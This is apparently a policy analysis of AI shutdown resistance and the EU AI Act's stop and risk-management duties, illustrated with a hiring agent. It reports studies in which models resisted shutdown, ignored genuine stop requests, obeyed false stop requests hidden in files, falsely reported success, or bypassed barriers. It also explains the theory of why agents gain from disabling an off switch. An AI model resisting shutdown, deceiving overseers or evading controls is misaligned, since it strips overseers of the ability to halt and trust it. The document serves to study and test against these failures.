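The usual argument that an AI system may resist a stop is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine whose sole objective is to fetch coffee fails if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch helps it succeed, even if it has no fear of death or instinct for survival.

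Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that staying switched on can serve one goal while harming another. A hiring agent that aims to fill a post the way the recruiter wants has a reason to stop when the recruiter objects. The general argument therefore doesn't establish whether an agent will avoid shutdown, because that depends on the agent's goals and how it weighs them.

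*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this choice in a simple model. A machine can act at once or defer to a person who may switch it off. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hiring agent has a batch of rejections ready to send. The batch has a 0.8 probability of being sound, which makes it worth +10 to the employer. It has a 0.2 probability of being worth −20 because the agent has misread the job requirements. An overseer who never errs would let a sound batch through and stop a bad one.

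Act at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Defer to a perfect overseer: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

An agent that aims to benefit the employer does better by deferring. Now suppose the overseer chooses wrongly in a share e of cases, whether the batch is good or bad.

Defer to a fallible overseer: 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

This falls below 4 once e exceeds one third. From then on, the agent expects better results if it ignores the overseer.

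An overseer's mistaken stops give the agent a reason to avoid oversight, but failures to stop it do not. Deferring to an inattentive overseer who never presses the button is worth 4, the same as acting at once. This is awkward because an employer should want its recruiter to stop the agent on reasonable suspicion, and some of those stops will be mistaken.

Confidence also makes deferring less attractive. If the agent puts the probability of a sound batch at 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so it should ignore an overseer who errs in more than about 10% of cases. If it is certain the batch is sound, it should ignore an overseer who carries any risk of a mistaken stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent that takes its objective for granted has an incentive to disable the off switch unless the person is perfectly rational. They recommend giving machines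 an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives.

The agent's uncertainty alone would be a poor basis for the stop duty. An agent that has misread a job requirement may be confident in its reading, so it may have little reason to defer when the recruiter needs to stop it. Article 14(4)(e) also gives the overseer the power to halt the system regardless of how the system estimates the overseer's judgement.

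### Thornley's theorems and the proposed solutions

Thornley's results apply to a wider range of agents. In his model, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Suppose an agent values a finished run at 10 and an interrupted run at 4, and the chance of a press is 50% if it does nothing. Leaving the button alone then has an expected value of 7. Cutting the chance of a press to 10% would raise the expected value to 9.4, while increasing the chance to 90% would lower it to 4.6.

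Thornley's first theorem does not depend on these numbers. An agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without one, and will reliably try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects after one. A "preference" here is a consistent pattern of choice and need not involve any feeling. Two further theorems extend the problem to agents that must give something up to influence the button, and show that more patient agents will give up more.

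The first theorem rests on six assumptions. Most are familiar conditions of rational choice, for example that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The assumption most specific to shutdown is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Some replies reject this assumption. Thorstad compares an agent that violates it to his dog, which would rather eat something it has found in the street but drops it when asked.

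Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. It would prefer good work to bad work among runs of the same length, but have no preference between a run that ends at three in the morning and one that ends at six. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would choose the longer run if it came with a small bonus. The same bonus would not make Thornley's agent prefer the longer run, so the prospect of finishing more work gives it no reason to protect the run from being stopped.

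Another solution is to rank the shutdown instruction strictly above the task, which philosophers call lexical priority. In an ordinary points system, an agent that gets 100 points for obeying a stop and one point for each completed file has a reason to disobey if disobeying lets it complete 200 files. Under lexical priority, no number of files can outweigh the stop instruction. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the instruction as a variable with two values, shut down or continue, and requires that blocking a shutdown the person wants always be a worse option for the machine. A yes-or-no instruction is much easier to specify than harmlessness. But under strict priority, an agent might neglect its work to keep checking whether a stop instruction has arrived.

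Conitzer explores the opposite approach, in which shutdown is the AI's primary goal and the useful task is secondary. Developers would place the AI inside a barrier that it could escape only with some dangerous ability, and put an off switch just outside. For example, they could set up a public website that shuts the AI down when it visits. An AI that gained unrestricted web access would visit the site and shut down, while one that couldn't would continue its task.

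Conitzer raises most of the objections himself. The AI might do damage on its way to the switch, or create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. Developers might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the barrier until it no longer serves as a warning. People might also come to depend on the AI before it reaches the switch. An agent that ranks emergency calls does not reach a safe state by switching itself off without warning, and the design does not help an overseer stop the agent earlier.

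Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make the system worse at its work. Perez, who is more worried about resistance, finds that engineers have made progress but have no robust solution. If the Act required a guarantee of corrigibility, providers of capable agents would have no established way to give one.

### How often models resist

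Thorstad describes the most comprehensive experiment on earlier models, by Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

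Clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three models by also explaining how to carry out the shutdown.

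Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence that AI would resist a stop in a catastrophe. It involved a single task with no harm at stake, and the models were told to finish it. His criticism matters less for Article 14, which also covers ordinary failures. A recruiter who presses the stop button needs the agent to halt, and an agent that carries on has failed whether the cause is conflicting instructions or self-protection.

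*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure, 15.8%, but for a different measure. The study placed 21 agents in simulated workplaces where nobody asked for anything harmful and the agent always had an acceptable way to proceed. Some scenarios gave the agent a motive to resist shutdown or restrictions. An AI judge recorded whether the agent took a specified risky action, such as deceiving someone or disclosing private data. Agents with the shutdown motive did so 15.8% of the time, compared with an average of 20.9% across all scenarios.

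An agent in that study could ignore a shutdown without taking the risky action the judge was looking for. Another could leak personal data and then stop when told, which would count as risky there but as compliant in the maths experiment. The 15.8% is an average over 21 agents, while the range of 88% to 95% covers only the three worst of thirteen models. Neither figure estimates how often a hiring agent would ignore a recruiter's instruction to stop.

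*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. It ran 63,000 tests on seven newer models, inserting a request to stop at different points in recorded runs of coding agents. When the models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the authorised operator, they failed to comply with 0.8% of requests during software repairs, 3.6% during command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. Non-compliance included refusing, asking for a delay and carrying on.

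In a smaller set of tests, the models could not check who had sent the request. The researchers also hid false stop requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Obeyed a hidden false request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
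| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

If stop requests aren't signed, a model that readily obeys them is easy to sabotage. An applicant could hide a stop request in a CV and halt the whole night's recruitment. A more suspicious model avoids this but may also ignore a genuine request from the recruiter. The signature check helped most models, but in the developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

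The reason stated in some responses was that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to work faster, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Such explanations may not reveal the real cause. In the tests without a signature check, 77% of the non-compliant responses did not stop, ask for a delay or explicitly refuse, so a recruiter waiting for a refusal message would have seen nothing unusual.

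These results cannot show that Grok has improved since the maths experiment, because the models in *ShutdownMod* had no opportunity to interfere with a shutdown mechanism. An agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a stop would have had a perfect score. The researchers also blocked the commands the models proposed, so a reply of "terminate" does not prove that a real agent would have halted. All the tasks involved software, so a hiring agent may behave differently.

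*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a broader review, examined 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. It rates the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean that the behaviour is improbable. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. The review adds that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviours realistically without unacceptable risks.

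A provider should treat failure to stop as a real possibility. How often it happens depends heavily on the model, the task and how the system receives the request. How often a system will deliberately try to prevent a stop is harder to estimate.

### Two readings of the stop duty

On the narrower reading, Article 14 only requires a stop that works whatever the system does. Point (e) concerns the overseer's ability to interrupt the system and does not mention the system's aims. If closing the gateway and withdrawing the agent's credentials reliably halt it, the provider has complied, even if the model would have ignored a request to stop. Recital 73 gives this reading some support because it calls for constraints that the system cannot override, which are needed only if a system might try to override them.

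Nannini and colleagues give a technical reason to build the stop outside the model. A model may learn to evade oversight from training texts in which people or organisations do so, or from reinforcement learning if evasion happened to earn a higher reward. It could then evade oversight even when its instructions clearly forbid it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider needs external constraints as well as instructions, and apply the same principle to access rights. An agent that only summarises email should not have permission to delete it, regardless of its prompt.

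Chen and colleagues found that a prompt asking one model to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour reduced its risky actions only from 20% to 17% of cases. The prompt prevented some risky actions but led to others in cases that had previously gone well. A separate AI filter did worse, correctly flagging only 0.25% of all cases when 20% were risky. A provider would do better to limit what the agent can do than to rely on a general-purpose filter to recognise misbehaviour.

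Under the wider reading, the system itself must not resist. Supporters of this reading can cite Article 14(1), which requires effective oversight. An agent can defeat oversight without touching the stop button, for instance by falsely reporting success, as some agents did in the live tests by Shapira and colleagues. Nannini and colleagues add that one agent in the same tests taught others to bypass safety policies.

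Recital 73 calls for a system that responds to its human operator, which resembles corrigibility, but a recital creates no duty of its own. The recital also refers to the whole system, including the software around the model. If that software halts every action when the operator presses the stop button, the system has responded, whatever text the model produces.

Article 9 provides a stronger argument. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must eliminate or reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible, and control the ones it cannot eliminate. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to consider the system's autonomy and adaptiveness when identifying risks.

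Published experiments make it hard for a provider to argue that it could not have foreseen an agent ignoring a stop request. Nannini and colleagues describe oversight evasion as empirically demonstrated across several kinds of agent, though Uuk and colleagues are more cautious about what such demonstrations prove. Article 9 does not require the provider to settle that disagreement, because a risk can be reasonably foreseeable without being common. Suppose two models rank applicants equally well, but one fails to comply with 12% of genuine stop requests and the other with 0.3%. A provider that chose the first model would have trouble showing that it had reduced the risk as far as feasible.

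However, Article 9 allows a residual risk that the provider can justify as acceptable. It does not require every safeguard to be inside the model, and a reliable external stop may reduce the remaining risk enough. The article therefore supports a duty to investigate and reduce resistance, but not to guarantee that it never happens. This duty leaves out much of what corrigibility requires under the criteria set out by Soares and colleagues.

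| Criterion of corrigibility | Closest duty under the Act |
|---|---|
| Tolerate or assist shutdown | The overseer must be able to halt the system; the system need not assist |
| Do not manipulate or deceive | No express rule in Article 14, but deceiving the overseer can make oversight ineffective and is a risk to manage under Article 9 |
| Repair broken safety measures | The provider must supply a working stop; the system need not repair it |
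| Preserve the ability to correct it as it evolves | The provider must keep the system compliant through planned changes and monitoring |

A strict duty not to resist a stop could also conflict with Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use or performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with nearly all the genuine requests but also with most of the false ones. This is another reason to send stop commands to the surrounding software, which can verify them, instead of relying on the model's general tendency to comply.

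As the narrower reading correctly holds, Article 14 does not require corrigibility as a separate property. But the model's behaviour still matters wherever the external stop is incomplete. If an agent can only rank candidates and send requests through one gateway, the provider may need little evidence about whether the agent would resist a stop. An agent that can write and run code, use other accounts or decide what the recruiter sees has more ways around the stop. The Hugging Face incident showed that agents can get past barriers their own developer had built. A provider that cannot contain such an agent must show that the agent does not resist, or reduce the agent's powers until containment works. If the provider can do neither, it cannot show that oversight is effective.

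### What a provider would test and document

The narrower reading calls for tests that assume the model will not cooperate with a stop, so the provider does not need to know what the model prefers. The provider can replace the model with a simple program that ignores every message and keeps issuing tool calls, then press the stop button at each of the hiring agent's twelve steps. The system passes if no new action gets through and every sub-agent and scheduled task ends. The provider should also check that the agent cannot change its own permissions, the stop software or the log.

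The wider reading adds tests of the model's actual behaviour. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises a useful standard from Carey and Everitt, called shutdown instructability. It requires that the system always shuts down when asked, that shutting it down is never harmful, and that the system ensures the command comes whenever continuing would do more harm than good on average. The second condition resembles the Act's safe state. The third goes beyond Article 14, but a provider could adopt a modest version in which the agent must report evidence of its own errors to the overseer.

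The paper's own definition is looser, allowing a system to resist temporarily if it shuts down later. That would be a bad standard for a hiring agent that sends two emails a second, because it could keep sending them while it resisted.

The method in *ShutdownMod* would suit a provider well because it works with recorded runs. The provider could take past recruitment runs and insert signed and unsigned stop requests, as well as false ones hidden in CVs. Using real runs also makes the model less likely to detect the test and behave better than usual. AI judges rated how much sessions resembled a test after a stop request. Sessions from real developers scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from actual use, while the two sets of benchmark tasks scored 0.95 and 0.98.

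A provider that tests whether an agent obeys a stop should also run at least one test of whether it tries to prevent one. The provider could plant an error in a simulated batch, tell the agent that serious errors lead to a halt, and compare the agent's summary for the recruiter with an independent log. If the agent leaves out the error more often when told this than when not, it may be trying to avoid a halt, and the recruiter should not rely on its summaries.

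Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The threshold determines how many tests the provider needs. If an agent obeys 100 out of 100 stop requests, the provider can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.3%, the agent would have to obey about 1,000 requests without a failure. Both figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use, so 1,000 versions of the same request would prove much less.

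| | External stop only | Duty of non-resistance as well |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | Whether the mechanism halts an agent that ignores all messages | Also whether the model complies with genuine requests, rejects false ones and reports its errors honestly |
| What counts as passing | No action gets through after the halt, at any step | Failure rates stay below limits fixed before the tests |
| What to document | The stop's location, who can operate it, and what the agent can reach or change | Also the model version, the test scenarios, all failures and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk |
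| When to repeat | After changes to the software, tools or permissions | Also after changes to the model, its instructions or its memory |

A provider that rents its model usually cannot retrain it to be more corrigible. It can compare models before choosing one and ask the supplier for the results of any loss-of-control assessment done under the Code of Practice. If tests show that a new version fails to stop after one genuine request in ten, the provider should keep the old version in service, even if the gateway halts both versions every time. The gateway may fail, and the model's response to the recruiter would then be the only safeguard.
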